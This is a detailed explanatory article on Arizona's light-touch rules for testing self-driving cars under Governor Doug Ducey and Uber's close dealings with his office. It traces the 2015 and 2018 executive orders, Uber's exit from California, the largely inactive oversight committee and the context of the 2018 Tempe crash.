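# Arizona's permissive rules for self-driving cars under Governor Doug Ducey, and Uber's part in them

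## What the 2015 executive order required of companies

Between 2015 and 2018, Arizona let companies test self-driving cars on public roads under some of the lightest rules in the United States. Doug Ducey, a Republican who became governor in January 2015, set this policy by executive order on 25 August that year. The company most closely tied to the policy is Uber, the ride-hailing company. Ducey welcomed Uber's test cars in December 2016, after California had taken them off its roads. On 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe.

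### Test cars, safety drivers and the two levels of government

A self-driving test car is usually a production car to which a developer has added an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes Uber's version in detail. The NTSB is the federal body that investigates crashes and makes recommendations it cannot enforce.

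By 2018 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the division that built and tested the cars, was using Volvo sport utility vehicles with a laser scanner on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Staff first mapped each route by driving it manually while the sensors recorded kerbs, signals and buildings. The system worked only on those mapped routes, and it located the car by matching its sensor data to the map. The person in the driver's seat started the system by pulling up a red knob and pressing a silver button. If that person braked, steered or accelerated, automated control ended immediately, an event engineers call a disengagement.

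That person is the safety driver ("vehicle operator" in the NTSB's report), who must watch the road and take over when the system fails. Uber ATG's system changed lanes, turned and stopped at lights by itself, but it was still in development and failures were expected. A fully autonomous vehicle can do all the driving without a human driver, and nobody had yet shown that Uber's cars could do this.

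Federal and state governments divide the regulation of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum performance standards for new vehicles and can act on defects, while the states control how people use vehicles on public roads, including licensing, registration and traffic law. An automated driving system is hard to place in this division because it is equipment that does the work of a driver. The NTSB found that as late as November 2019, NHTSA had set no required standard for such systems and had proposed no procedure for testing them.

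NHTSA had issued only advice. In a 2013 policy paper, it urged states to require a licensed driver in the driver's seat of every test car. Harris quotes that passage in *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public*, which IEEE Spectrum published the month after Ducey's order. In September 2016, the agency published basic guidance for developers and a plan for voluntary safety self-assessments. A second version, a year later, listed twelve safety elements for companies to consider, but NHTSA would not require or approve assessments. It could still investigate a dangerous vehicle and, if necessary, recall it.

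The decision about testing therefore fell mostly to the states, and in Arizona the governor made it. An executive order is a governor's instruction to the agencies under his control. It can set their priorities and procedures, but it cannot repeal a statute, and a later governor can withdraw it. Arizona's legislators had so far rejected bills to legalise self-driving cars, according to the Arizona Daily Star, which reported on the day of the announcement that driverless vehicles were "not yet legal" on the state's public roads. State officials disagreed, reasoning that companies could test because no law forbade it. KJZZ's *Arizona Gov. Ducey Welcomes Uber's Self-Driving Pilot* (2016) described the law as the officials did. McCormley and Wochner (2019), in *The Road Ahead*, a briefing from an Arizona law firm, still found no state legislation on automated driving.

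### From ride-hailing to the order

Ducey came to self-driving cars through ride-hailing. Arizona's Department of Weights and Measures had pursued drivers who worked for the new ride-hailing apps. Early in 2015 Ducey dismissed the department's head and then closed the department. By April he had signed a law legalizing ride-hailing, which he later listed among the signs of Uber's progress in the state. The Associated Press reported in *Uber to work with UofA on mapping, self-driving cars* (2015) that Ducey thought Uber created jobs and that the state should help the company, not hinder it.

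Four months later, Ducey applied the same thinking to self-driving cars. He signed the order as part of a joint announcement with Uber at the University of Arizona in Tucson, where the company was starting a research partnership on mapping and optics. Uber had given the governor's office suggestions for the order.

### The order, clause by clause

Ducey opened Executive Order 2015-09 ("the 2015 order") by declaring that it was in Arizona's interest to allow the testing and operation of self-driving cars on "certain public roads". DeArman quotes this statement of purpose in *The Wild, Wild West*, a 2019 case study in the Arizona Law Review.

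In the order's broadest clause, Ducey directed the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT), which registers vehicles, along with the Department of Public Safety and all other state agencies, to "undertake any necessary steps" (quoted in McCormley and Wochner) to help companies test and run self-driving cars on Arizona's public roads. ADOT kept a power to make rules, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* summarises it as a power to add rules necessary to support the vehicles. If that summary is accurate, even the rule-making power was meant to promote self-driving cars.

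Another clause authorised pilot programmes with the state's universities. Harris quotes its wording, which allowed them "regardless of whether the operator is physically present in the vehicle", so the operator could be in an office watching a video feed. Every other state that had passed a law on testing had followed NHTSA's advice and required a driver in the car.

The order also created the Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, an advisory body within the governor's office. Ducey named its members on 16 March 2016 (Sonoran News, *Governor Doug Ducey appoints Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*, 2016). Despite its name, the committee's task was to advise agencies and universities on "how best to advance" testing, according to its official ADOT page, *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*.

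Then come four rules for the companies, which the law firm Snell & Wilmer reproduced when Uber moved its cars to Arizona:

- Only an employee, a contractor or another person authorised by the developer could operate the vehicle.
- Someone had to monitor the vehicle, and an operator had to be able to direct its movement if it needed assistance.
- The people operating it had to hold a licence to drive in the United States.
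- The owner had to submit proof of financial responsibility (evidence, such as insurance, of an ability to pay for damage) in an amount and on a form set by ADOT's director.

The monitoring rule was the only one that concerned the driving system, and it lacked detail. It did not define monitoring or set a minimum number of people or a training standard, whereas California already required special training for safety drivers. It also allowed the operator to be outside the car. Snell & Wilmer's summary lists "a licensed driver in the car" among the requirements, which is stricter than the text the firm quotes. DeArman objects that the order did not settle who would be liable after a crash or how the state would protect other people on the road.

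### Which cars the four rules covered

Most accounts are unclear about which tests these rules governed. In the order as quoted by Snell & Wilmer, the sentence introducing the rules applies them to vehicles "in such pilot programs". Under a literal reading, none of the four rules applied to a company that tested on city streets without a university partner.

Some readers thought the whole order was about campuses. Harris thought the pilot programs were confined to university grounds, and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor he interviewed, expected something like a low-speed shuttle in a small area, where mistakes would do less damage. A decade later, *Policymakers tread the swirling waters of AI innovation*, an essay by the Arizona State University scholar Hartley, still described the order as permission to test on university campuses.

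Federal and state bodies have mostly read the order more broadly. The Department of Energy and DeArman both leave out the phrase about pilot programmes and list the operator rules as though they applied to all testing. The NTSB treated the order as the regulation in force for all automated vehicles in Arizona when Uber ATG began testing there. In its 2018 announcement of a revised order, carried by Yuma News Now as *Governor Ducey updates autonomous vehicle executive order*, the state credited the 2015 order with safety guidelines for testing and operation in general.

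The order does not seem to have restricted companies to university pilots. Its instruction to agencies covered public roads within Arizona, and the surviving quotations from it do not mention universities. *Autonomous vehicles are in Arizona, and ADOT is on board* (Wegner, 2016), an article on the department's own website, reports that by October 2016 Google was driving cars in Chandler and Ahwatukee, and General Motors was driving prototypes in Scottsdale. ADOT was publicizing these tests, so it evidently did not think that a company needed a university pilot to go ahead.

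The four rules are separate from the permission to test, and their quoted wording favours the narrow reading. Most likely, anyone could test on public roads, the rules as written applied only to the university pilots, and officials later spoke of them as if they applied to everyone. The difference was small for a company with a licensed employee at the wheel of an insured car. It matters most for monitoring, because on the narrow reading the order did not require anyone to watch over a self-driving car on an ordinary Phoenix street, and only general traffic law applied to the person in the driver's seat.

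### A test on a Phoenix street in 2016

ADOT's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), issued on 22 December, covers most of what a developer needed to do at the time to run one converted car, with a safety driver, on a street in Phoenix. The department advertised that Arizona had "no special permits or licensing required" and applied the same registration requirements to autonomous vehicles as to any other vehicle.

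| Item | Did Arizona require it? |
|---|---|
| Vehicle registration | Yes, on ordinary terms |
| Proof of insurance or other financial responsibility | Yes |
| Driving licence for the safety driver | Yes, an ordinary one |
| Testing permit | No |
| Application describing the system or the route | No |
| Safety plan or training programme | No |
| Mechanical inspection of the converted car | No |
| Regular reports on mileage, disengagements or test results | No |

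Arizona tests some cars for emissions but, as the NTSB noted, requires no mechanical inspection of any car, so self-driving cars got no special exemption. Having no inspection makes some sense for a car built to federal standards and little changed since, but less for one whose developer has added a new system to control the brakes and steering. No federal standard existed for such systems either.

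Arizona also did not require self-certification, in which a company states in writing that its vehicle meets the rules and officials accept this without first doing a technical review. The state added that requirement in a second executive order in March 2018, and only for cars with no person inside. California, by contrast, required a permit before testing. Uber refused to apply for one, so its cars were on their way to Arizona when ADOT issued its statement.

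### The official case for light rules

Ducey's most frequent argument was economic. At the signing he spoke of jobs and of new optics research at the University of Arizona. When he appointed the Oversight Committee, he also cited wider transport options and public safety, and said the state had to adapt its policies to stay competitive. Companies came to Arizona, and in 2017 the New York Times ran an article, "Where Self-Driving Cars Go to Learn", on how the state had turned itself into a "live laboratory" for the technology. Chamber Business News' *Arizona's agility as self-driving vehicle testbed* (2023) repeated the phrase approvingly.

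Wegner based the safety argument on the record of human drivers, citing 891 deaths on Arizona's roads in 2015 and about 35,000 a year nationally. He wrote that autonomous vehicles could "virtually eliminate crashes", since computers do not drive drunk or distracted. He also expected them to let blind and disabled people travel alone. These benefits of a finished product give a state a reason to want the technology soon, but they are little help in judging how much risk an unfinished prototype poses to the people around it.

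Snell & Wilmer reported that the governor's office also believed heavier rules would, for the time being, raise costs, delay an important technology and curtail competition. ADOT's director, quoted by Hartley, said "we shouldn't be getting in the way by prescribing regulations" before anyone knew how the equipment would perform. This argument has some force against detailed performance standards, which NHTSA had not written either, but it is a poor objection to reporting duties. Requiring companies to report disengagements and crashes would have helped the state learn how the equipment performed without prescribing anything about the car's design.

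Some legislators were also content to leave liability to others. One told the New York Times, in another remark that Hartley quotes, that he would wait for the insurance industry to guide regulators on who should pay when a driverless car crashed.

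## How Uber and the governor's office worked together

Most of the evidence about Uber's dealings with Ducey's staff comes from emails that the governor's office released in response to public records requests. The Guardian, which received them in September 2017, published the first story on 28 March 2018, ten days after the Tempe crash. The Associated Press account ran on CBS News as *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*. 12 News, a Phoenix television station, obtained several dozen of the emails through its own request. Other outlets mostly repeated passages from the Guardian's story, so details that appear only in those outlets are second-hand.

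### From the first meeting to the Uber Eats tweet

About a month into his term, Ducey met David Plouffe, an Uber senior vice-president who had once managed a campaign for Barack Obama, and Justin Kintz, Uber's head of policy for the Americas. The account of the meeting is second-hand, from Gizmodo's *Emails Show How Uber Wooed Arizona Governor Before Fatal Crash*, but the article also quotes an email that Kintz sent Ducey days later. Kintz wrote that Uber's leaders were excited "to expand our footprint in Arizona" and encouraged by the legislature's interest in a permanent legal framework for ride-hailing. Uber had good reason to court the new governor, because his predecessor, Jan Brewer, had vetoed a ride-hailing bill the year before.

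Ducey signed one that April, and Uber hoped to use the ceremony for advertising. Its staff asked for his shirt size so that he could wear the company's logo, according to CleanTechnica's *Uber Had Special Autonomous Testing Deal With Arizona Governor*, another retelling of the Guardian's story. Ducey wore a plain blue shirt instead. Afterwards, Kintz emailed the governor's chief of staff, calling Ducey "a real thought leader on these innovation issues".

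The University of Arizona agreement is better documented, because Uber announced it on 25 August 2015, the day Ducey signed the 2015 order. Uber gave the College of Optical Sciences $25,000, which the Arizona Daily Star reported was for scholarships. It also made Tucson a base for its mapping cars, and the university's lens specialists were to help improve the images those cars captured. Thompson, writing on Uber's blog that day, thanked Ducey and mentioned that he had welcomed self-driving cars "just this morning".

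The gift was small and went to a public university, and none of the emails quoted in the press links it to the terms of the order, although CleanTechnica hints that it bought official favour. The joint announcement does show that Uber and the governor's office had planned the day together.

The report that Uber gave Ducey's staff suggestions for the order has weaker support. CleanTechnica says in one sentence that Uber suggested some of the language, but it quotes no email and does not say which language. The Associated Press account of the emails does not mention any such suggestions. In September 2015 Harris, who later wrote the Guardian's story, thought the order "looks to have been written with Uber in mind", and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told him that the company had probably suggested this approach. Both were inferring this from the order and the circumstances. The inference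 is plausible, since companies often comment on rules that affect them, but it does not show which clauses, if any, came from Uber.

The Associated Press is the best source on the smaller favours. Ducey's aides set up meetings for Uber and referred its executives to Phoenix city officials when the company was trying to get an airport ban lifted. Uber invited a senior aide to work from its offices while he was in San Francisco, but he did not accept. CleanTechnica describes this as a promise of office space for Arizona's government employees, which is much broader than what the Associated Press found.

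In July 2016 Uber was about to launch its food delivery service, Uber Eats, in Arizona. Taylor Patterson, the company's communications director, emailed Ducey's office to ask for a welcoming tweet "sometime tomorrow" and supplied the text, which Gizmodo reproduces. Ducey tweeted about the service the next day, 12 July, with a link to its website. His spokesman Patrick Ptak later defended the tweet, saying the office often promoted news of jobs coming to the state. Governors do commonly promote such news, and Uber had opened a customer support centre in Phoenix the year before, but companies less often write the governor's message and choose the day.

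These favours show that by the summer of 2016 the relationship had become so informal that Uber's staff could write to the governor's aides with a request and expect help. None of the favours concerned the safety of self-driving cars.

### The August 2016 tests

The email that later caused the most trouble was from Ashwini Chhabra, Uber's head of policy development, to Danny Seiden, Ducey's deputy chief of staff. 12 News printed the fullest version, in which Chhabra wrote that "starting this weekend" Uber would test "some self-driving functionality" with safety drivers at the wheel. He added that the cars would not look much different from what was already on the road, but he "wanted to flag it" anyway. He said Uber's team wanted to give the local police a heads-up, and asked whether Seiden could recommend "someone discreet in Phoenix PD they can reach out to".

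12 News dates the email only to August 2016, but Gizmodo, following the Guardian, dates it to the 19th. The governor's office independently supported that date in a statement printed in ABC15's *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber*, saying that a newspaper article of 15 August had appeared "four days before the email was sent". The 19th was a Friday, so "this weekend" most likely meant 20 and 21 August.

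Uber's cars in Tucson had carried laser scanners and cameras since 2015, but people drove them. Chhabra announced that software would now do some of the driving. A passer-by would have had trouble noticing the change, because the equipment would look much the same and a person would still sit in the driver's seat. Chhabra did not explain whether "what's already on the road" meant Uber's own mapping cars or other companies' test cars.

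Chhabra's email was a courtesy to a political ally. He did not ask for permission, and Arizona's rules did not require him to. CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny* points out that neither Uber nor the state had a legal duty to tell the public. The published text of the email leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know, including the number of cars, the streets and the training of the safety drivers.

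CBS News misreads the request as asking Seiden to send someone discreet to the police. Uber wanted the name of a "discreet" police officer whom its own team could contact. Chhabra wanted few people to know about the tests at first, but it is unclear whether he meant an officer who would keep them from the press or merely one who would take a courtesy call without making a fuss.

### San Francisco and California's permit

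In September 2016 Uber launched a self-driving fleet in Pittsburgh, with much publicity. On 14 December it began offering customers rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. For two years California had required a permit for such tests, and Uber had deliberately not applied for one.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote that same day to Anthony Levandowski, Uber's head of self-driving technology. According to the letter, reprinted in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016), a company with a permit had to show that it could pay for damage and had trained its test drivers on the technology. It also had to notify the DMV of collisions and report when a driver had to disengage the system for safety reasons. Twenty companies had accepted these terms, for 130 vehicles and more than 480 drivers. The DMV's lawyer wrote that Uber's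 launch would have been legal with a permit.

The fee was trivial, at $150 a year for ten vehicles and twenty drivers when the rules were new (Autoblog, 2014). Yvkoff (2016) reported in *Did a Twitter Campaign Draw Uber’s Self-Driving Cars to Arizona* that companies also needed $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance, and described the process as neither complicated nor lengthy. Each driver had to take a defensive driving course and sit in the driver's seat, able to take control at any time.

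Uber argued that California's rules did not cover its cars. The state's definition of an autonomous vehicle, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*, applied to vehicles that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human. Uber reasoned that its cars were not legally autonomous because they needed a human to monitor them.

The definition makes more sense as a description of what the technology is built to do, whether or not someone is watching it during a test. Uber's argument that a human monitor exempted its cars is not absurd on the wording alone, but California required a person in the driver's seat of every test car, so the permit would have applied to nobody. Galvan (2016) observed in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* that the company promoted the same cars as "self-driving", which did not help its case.

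The launch also went badly on the street. KQED reported that a video showed one of the Volvos rolling through a red light outside the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, and the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition noted that the cars seemed unable to make a legal right turn across a bike lane. On 16 December, two state lawyers warned Levandowski in *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber* (Neri and Tigno, 2016) that the Attorney General would go to court unless Uber removed the cars.

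On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 of Uber's cars, saying they "were not properly marked as test vehicles". Uber stopped the tests that day, though KQED could not establish whether this was before or after the revocation. The DMV's director, Jean Shiomoto, offered to speed up an application, but Uber said it did not plan to apply.

The duty to report disengagements seems a likelier motive for Uber's departure than the $150 fee, which Jalopnik's *Arizona's Governor Allowed Uber To Test Autonomous Cars In 2016* gives as the reason. The fee cannot have been the reason for a company that was running a fleet of modified Volvos and had trucks ready to move them. Yvkoff thought the reporting duty was perhaps more important than the insurance. The reports, which Arizona did not require, would have put Uber's takeovers on record alongside those of its competitors. Publicly, Uber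 stuck to its argument about the definition.

### "Open arms and wide open roads"

Ducey started advertising Arizona to Uber on Twitter on the day California revoked the registrations. Estes (2016) reported in *Uber Ditches California, Moves Self-Driving Pilot to Arizona* that the company had loaded 16 cars onto trucks by the next morning, 22 December.

The tweets probably did little to bring Uber to the state, though Yvkoff wondered whether they had. Uber had already tested self-driving cars in Arizona, and it had warned California that it might take its vehicles somewhere with friendlier rules. Its spokesperson said that Uber would be "expanding our self-driving pilot there", which implies that a pilot already existed. The company declined to comment when Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, asked whether the trouble in San Francisco had prompted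 the move.

Ducey said in a written statement that day that his state would receive Uber's cars "with open arms and wide open roads", and he accused California of holding back new technology through bureaucracy and regulation. His office published the statement under the title "Governor Ducey Tells Uber 'CA May Not Want You, But AZ Does'", which DeArman cites. Ducey also described the 2015 order as emphasizing "most importantly, public safety", though it set no safety test for the cars.

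Ducey's staff put up a welcome banner near the State Capitol in Phoenix. The truck arrived there late on the morning of Friday, 23 December, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona governor welcomes Uber self-driving cars*, and Ducey met it in front of reporters. 12 News counted three Volvos on board. A later Fox 10 story, *Did Governor allow Uber to test self-driving cars in secret?*, quotes him telling the company, "incredible new technology, a lot to be proven out". So he knew the system was unproven when he welcomed it, and he attached no conditions.

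Uber held a launch event for its tests at Arizona State University in Tempe on 21 February 2017. That day Ducey thanked Uber on Twitter for "the smooth ride" in one of its cars. Phoenix New Times' *Ducey's Drive-By* reproduces the tweet, which is better evidence of when he first rode than the Associated Press's date of April. The Office of the Arizona Governor later listed the welcome among its achievements, under a heading that called Arizona the "global HQ for driverless car companies".

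### Were the August tests secret?

Ducey did not mention the August tests when he welcomed the cars in December. After the emails came out in March 2018, his critics accused him of letting Uber test in secret. The Associated Press reported that Uber had begun testing on public roads "without informing the public", and Phoenix New Times wrote that Ducey had not told the public about Uber's self-driving cars until that December. The Arizona Democratic Party's executive director, Herschel Fink, said the governor had "violated the trust of hardworking Arizonans".

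Ptak, a spokesman for Ducey's office, called the allegation "100 percent false". Another spokesman, Daniel Scarpinato, told Phoenix New Times that critics had, if anything, found the governor "too braggadocious" about self-driving cars. To support its denial, the office cited the 2015 order, a newspaper article and the notice to the police.

Anyone who read the public order in August 2015 knew that the governor wanted companies to test self-driving cars, but they could not have learned from it that Uber started doing so a year later.

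The newspaper article is weaker evidence than the office suggested. It appeared in the Arizona Capitol Times on 15 August 2016, the day of the Oversight Committee's meeting, and began by saying that readers shouldn't be shocked by a car with nobody's hands on the wheel. An Arizona Daily Star story with the same opening lines names Google and General Motors as the companies testing on Arizona's streets and mentions Uber only as the University of Arizona's research partner. KJZZ's *Tech First, Regulations Second* (2016), broadcast the day after the meeting, also names only Google and General Motors. This is unsurprising because Uber's tests had not begun.

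Jalopnik quotes Scarpinato asking how a programme could be secret if Uber had notified police in Arizona's largest city. He based this on the email itself, in which Chhabra says only that his team would like to tell the police and asks for a name. The email is good evidence that Uber intended to notify them, but it does not establish that anyone did. Even if someone did, telling one discreet officer would not have amounted to telling the public.

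Uber confirmed that it had made no announcement in Arizona and said it had been focused on the launch in Pittsburgh, according to Jalopnik. That fits the timing, since the launch was only weeks away, but it explains the lack of a press release better than the request for discretion. The governor's office declined to tell the Guardian why it had not publicised the tests.

Press coverage from December 2016 suggests that people outside the two organisations knew little. Kokalitcheva, reporting on Uber's move from San Francisco, wrote that the company had first put self-driving cars on the road in Pittsburgh in September and would "begin testing" the Volvos in Arizona in the coming weeks. She had asked Uber about its Arizona plans but evidently still did not know what had happened in August.

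Much of the dispute is over what "secret" refers to. The governor's office was right that self-driving tests in Arizona were public knowledge in August 2016, but Uber's tests were not, and the office offered no evidence specifically about them. The published emails contain no agreement to hide anything. CleanTechnica first wrote of a "secret" deal between Ducey and Uber, then changed the word to "special", but the emails quoted in the press record no deal at all. Uber told a friendly governor's office what it was about to do, and neither told the public, so "unannounced" is more accurate than "secret".

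12 News said it was hard to call self-driving cars a secret in Arizona that summer, citing the order, the university agreement, the committee's meeting and the Google cars already on the streets. But it complained that every company in the state tested "in secrecy", because Ducey did not require any of them to report on test drives, safety or performance. If Uber had issued a press release in August 2016, people in Phoenix would have learned that its cars were on their streets, but not how often the safety drivers had to take over.

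## How the state supervised testing before the crash

The 2015 order created the Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, which was nominally the state's supervisor of self-driving cars. Ducey took almost seven months to appoint its members. According to Sonoran News, the original nine were two each from ADOT, the Department of Public Safety (the state police), the Department of Insurance and the University of Arizona, and one from the governor's office. The university was Uber's research partner. Nobody on the list represented pedestrians or the cities where companies were testing.

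### A committee to advance testing

The committee had no power to approve a company's tests, inspect its cars or order them off the road, and supervision usually requires some power of this kind. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* sets out the 2015 order clause by clause and lists no task for the committee beyond advising on how to advance testing. ADOT's director made the rules, so the committee could only have proposed a training standard for safety drivers, for example, to him. The order did not require companies to tell the committee anything.

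Kevin Biesty, ADOT's deputy director for policy, sat on the oversight committee. In Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*, from soon after the appointments, he said that members were looking for ways to advance the technology and remove any regulation that could get in its way. Much of what he described was infrastructure, such as sensors in the roadway to guide cars through junctions. He expected the committee to explore who would be liable for a crash. He was already confident about safety, saying that self-driving cars had proved safer than human drivers in controlled tests.

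ADOT gave the committee's safety role slightly more emphasis in December 2016, when it said the committee would work with companies to create "the most supportive environment possible while also promoting public safety". It did not explain what the committee would do if the two aims conflicted.

An advisory body can still do useful work on safety. Pennsylvania, where Uber was also testing, set up a task force in June 2016 that included police, motorists and technology companies, and it later wrote the state's guidance for testers. But as the NTSB points out, that guidance came out only in July 2018, so Pennsylvania had none either when Uber first tested there. DeArman wants Arizona's legislature to create a task force with the power to regulate, which Ducey's committee lacked.

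### Two meetings

The committee first met on Monday, 15 August 2016, ten days short of a year after Ducey signed the order. In a notice the Friday before, *Self-Driving Vehicles Oversight Committee to hold its first meeting* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation invited businesses and the public to bring their ideas.

According to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee Minutes* (2016), the committee now had ten members, all of whom attended the meeting, and Brian Townsend would be the chair. Biesty went through the executive order, and then the department's director, John Halikowski, gave a slide talk called "Autonomous Vehicles 101".

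Four members of the public spoke. Peter Koegel, the head of XOffice, and Tim Grainey of Strategic Research Initiatives both offered to help, and Koegel said he had worked on a similar project in Germany. Suzanne Holmes was worried about computer hacking, which had been in the news. Brian Murray offered a briefing on Google. The committee members agreed to meet again in October and possibly visit a Google site, and Townsend closed the meeting at 1:45 pm.

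The minutes are short and may leave out some of the discussion, but they record no vote, no advice to any agency and no mention of Uber. Four days after the meeting, Uber told the state about its coming tests in Phoenix by writing to the governor's deputy chief of staff.

Accounts differ on whether the committee ever met again. ADOT's committee page lists only the August meeting. *New Rules*, a March 2018 article in Phoenix New Times, says the committee met once, "or perhaps twice". ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018) reports a second meeting in October 2016, at which nobody took minutes. The governor's office told the station that members had used it to review new federal guidelines. The timing fits, since NHTSA had released its guidance in September. A second meeting therefore probably took place, but we don't know who attended, how long it lasted or what anyone said.

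The committee did not formally meet in 2017, the first full year of Uber's testing in the state, or in 2018 before the crash. John Simpson of the group Consumer Watchdog told ABC15, "I have no idea what they were supposed to be doing." ADOT told ABC15 that no guideline set the number of meetings and that members had kept talking informally. The governor's office said the committee had fulfilled its purpose under the order by reviewing first the order and then the federal guidelines. This is defensible because the order asked for so little, but the office did not mention any advice from either review.

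The office also said in its defence that the Department of Public Safety, ADOT and the governor's policy team had continually advised Ducey on safety. They may have done so, but the office cited no record of that advice. In the same statement, it wrongly said that the 2015 order required an operator behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle, when the order allowed remote operators.

### The agencies in 2017

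With the committee inactive, the agencies supervised testing through their ordinary work. Phoenix New Times collected several officials' descriptions of this supervision from the year before the crash. In June 2017 Biesty told the Arizona Republic, "you just need to be a registered, insured vehicle just like anybody else". ADOT had said much the same when Uber's cars arrived the previous December, and it had not used its rule-making power in the meantime.

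Liability was the only safety subject that Biesty had said the committee would explore, and the Department of Insurance was the natural place to work on it. Hartley attributes the remark about waiting for the insurance industry to a legislator, while Phoenix New Times attributes it to the department's head. The state issued no guidance on liability that year.

Police officers were the officials most likely to encounter the cars on the road. In October 2017 Lieutenant David Ramer of the police in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, told Phoenix New Times that there was "no protocol in place" for driverless vehicles. Chandler was a base for Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project. Chandler police recorded three accidents involving test cars in 2017 and found one of the cars, which had a driver, at fault for an illegal left turn. Crash records like these were among the few facts public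 officials had about the tests. The companies preferred not to disclose how far their cars travelled between human interventions, for competitive reasons.

The state left much to the companies, including whether to carry passengers. None of the four rules in the 2015 order dealt with passengers, whereas California bans testers from charging a fare. Uber ATG picked up Uber customers in its test cars until November 2017, when it chose to stop so it could concentrate on development. The NTSB's factual report calls them paying customers, but its final report says the rides were free.

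### The 2018 order, step by step

Ducey signed Executive Order 2018-04 ("the 2018 order") on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash. According to the order, 600 autonomous cars were operating on Arizona's public roads by then. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona roads without human behind the wheel* (2018) repeats this figure.

Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, explained the timing of the new rules in Brodie's *Gov. Ducey Sets New Rules Of The Road For Autonomous Vehicles*. He said that only one or two companies had been active on a large scale in 2015, and that many more were now asking to test. He told Phoenix New Times that NHTSA's September 2017 guidance had been a "seminal moment in the industry". Ducey's spokesman, Daniel Scarpinato, told the Arizona Daily Star that the state did not want "Joe's Driverless Car Company" putting "some jalopy with bad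 technology on the road".

The order divided cars by whether a person was inside. A company testing with someone in the car had to follow federal law, state law and ADOT's rules, as it already did. The NTSB, which quotes this clause, found no other safety requirement for such cars. A company testing with nobody inside had to send ADOT a written statement, in which it acknowledged that the car:

- met federal vehicle safety standards, or had an exemption from NHTSA;
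- could reach a "minimal risk condition";
- met all registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

A company could truthfully certify that its car met federal standards even if no outsider had examined the driving software, because no federal standard covered automated driving systems. The NTSB concluded that the sensors and computers Uber added to its Volvos had not affected the cars' compliance with any federal standard.

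The minimal risk condition was the only item about the driving system itself. The order defined it as a low-risk mode in which the car reaches "a reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop", after a failure that leaves the system unable to do all of the driving. For example, a car that loses its laser scanner might pull over and park. The requirement makes sense when no human can take over, but it does little about a system that misreads the road without detecting a fault, because nothing then triggers the stop.

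ADOT had no process for checking whether any of this was true, according to the NTSB, so companies certified themselves. The order said that a company that complied would count as "licensed to operate the vehicle", so Phoenix New Times called it "a type of licensing system", but no official had to examine the car or its software first.

The sources disagree on when companies had to file the statement. Phoenix New Times reported that companies already testing driverless cars had 60 days to comply, which would have run out on 30 April. The NTSB describes the statement as due within 60 days of the start of testing, which would have let a newcomer run empty cars for two months before filing. The newspaper's version is more likely, because Arizona's later statute allows 60 days only for operations that have already begun, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles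 Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*. That rule probably came from the order.

If a company failed to submit the statement, ADOT's director could "immediately issue a cease and desist letter" revoking its permission to operate driverless cars, regardless of how its cars drove. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations* summarises the order as also allowing the state to suspend or revoke permission to test if a company broke any applicable law. The state still had no routine way of finding out when it should stop tests.

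Finally, the order told the Department of Public Safety to prepare police and other first responders for cars with no driver. The department's resulting *Law Enforcement Protocol for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) is dated 14 May, eight weeks after the crash. It requires each company to name the cities where it operates and explain how to reach a support specialist, recognise whether the car is driving itself, and move or tow it safely. If a driverless car breaks a traffic law and causes a collision, an officer may send the registered owner a citation by email or post.

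### Which cars had to comply

Uber ATG kept 40 test cars in Tempe. The order did not require a written statement for any of them because they always had at least one operator inside, so the company filed none. The NTSB and the Department of Energy both say the statement was required only for cars with no person present. Neither says that the person had to be in the driver's seat, so on a literal reading, an employee in the back would have been enough to exempt a car.

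Ducey's announcement obscured this. As carried by Yuma News Now, it said the order required "all automated driving systems" to comply with safety standards, and it listed the safe stop among the requirements. A reader would reasonably have thought the new rule covered the Uber cars already driving around Tempe.

Some reporters also overstated the role of federal standards. The document NHTSA had adopted the year before was voluntary guidance, but the Arizona Daily Star and KJZZ both reported that companies now had to comply with its standards, and the Star gave object detection as an example. The NTSB traces the minimal risk condition to the guidance, but does not list object detection among the things a company had to certify.

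The number of cars the statement covered is uncertain. Rose Law Group Reporter says Waymo was already testing with no driver behind the wheel, while Phoenix New Times believed that most test cars, and perhaps all, still had drivers. The state did not collect regular reports that could have settled the question.

### The end of the "Wild West"?

News outlets disagreed on whether Ducey's order tightened Arizona's rules for self-driving tests or loosened them further. Phoenix New Times said in its headline that Arizona would "No Longer Be the Wild West" for the tests, and wrote that Ducey had ended the era of unfettered companies. The Arizona Daily Star also described "new, stricter rules". Rose Law Group Reporter's headline instead focused on cars without a human behind the wheel, and the law firm that publishes it praised Ducey's foresight. Smart Cities Dive contrasted the order with California's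 heavier restrictions and noted that Arizona "prides itself on staying out of the companies' way".

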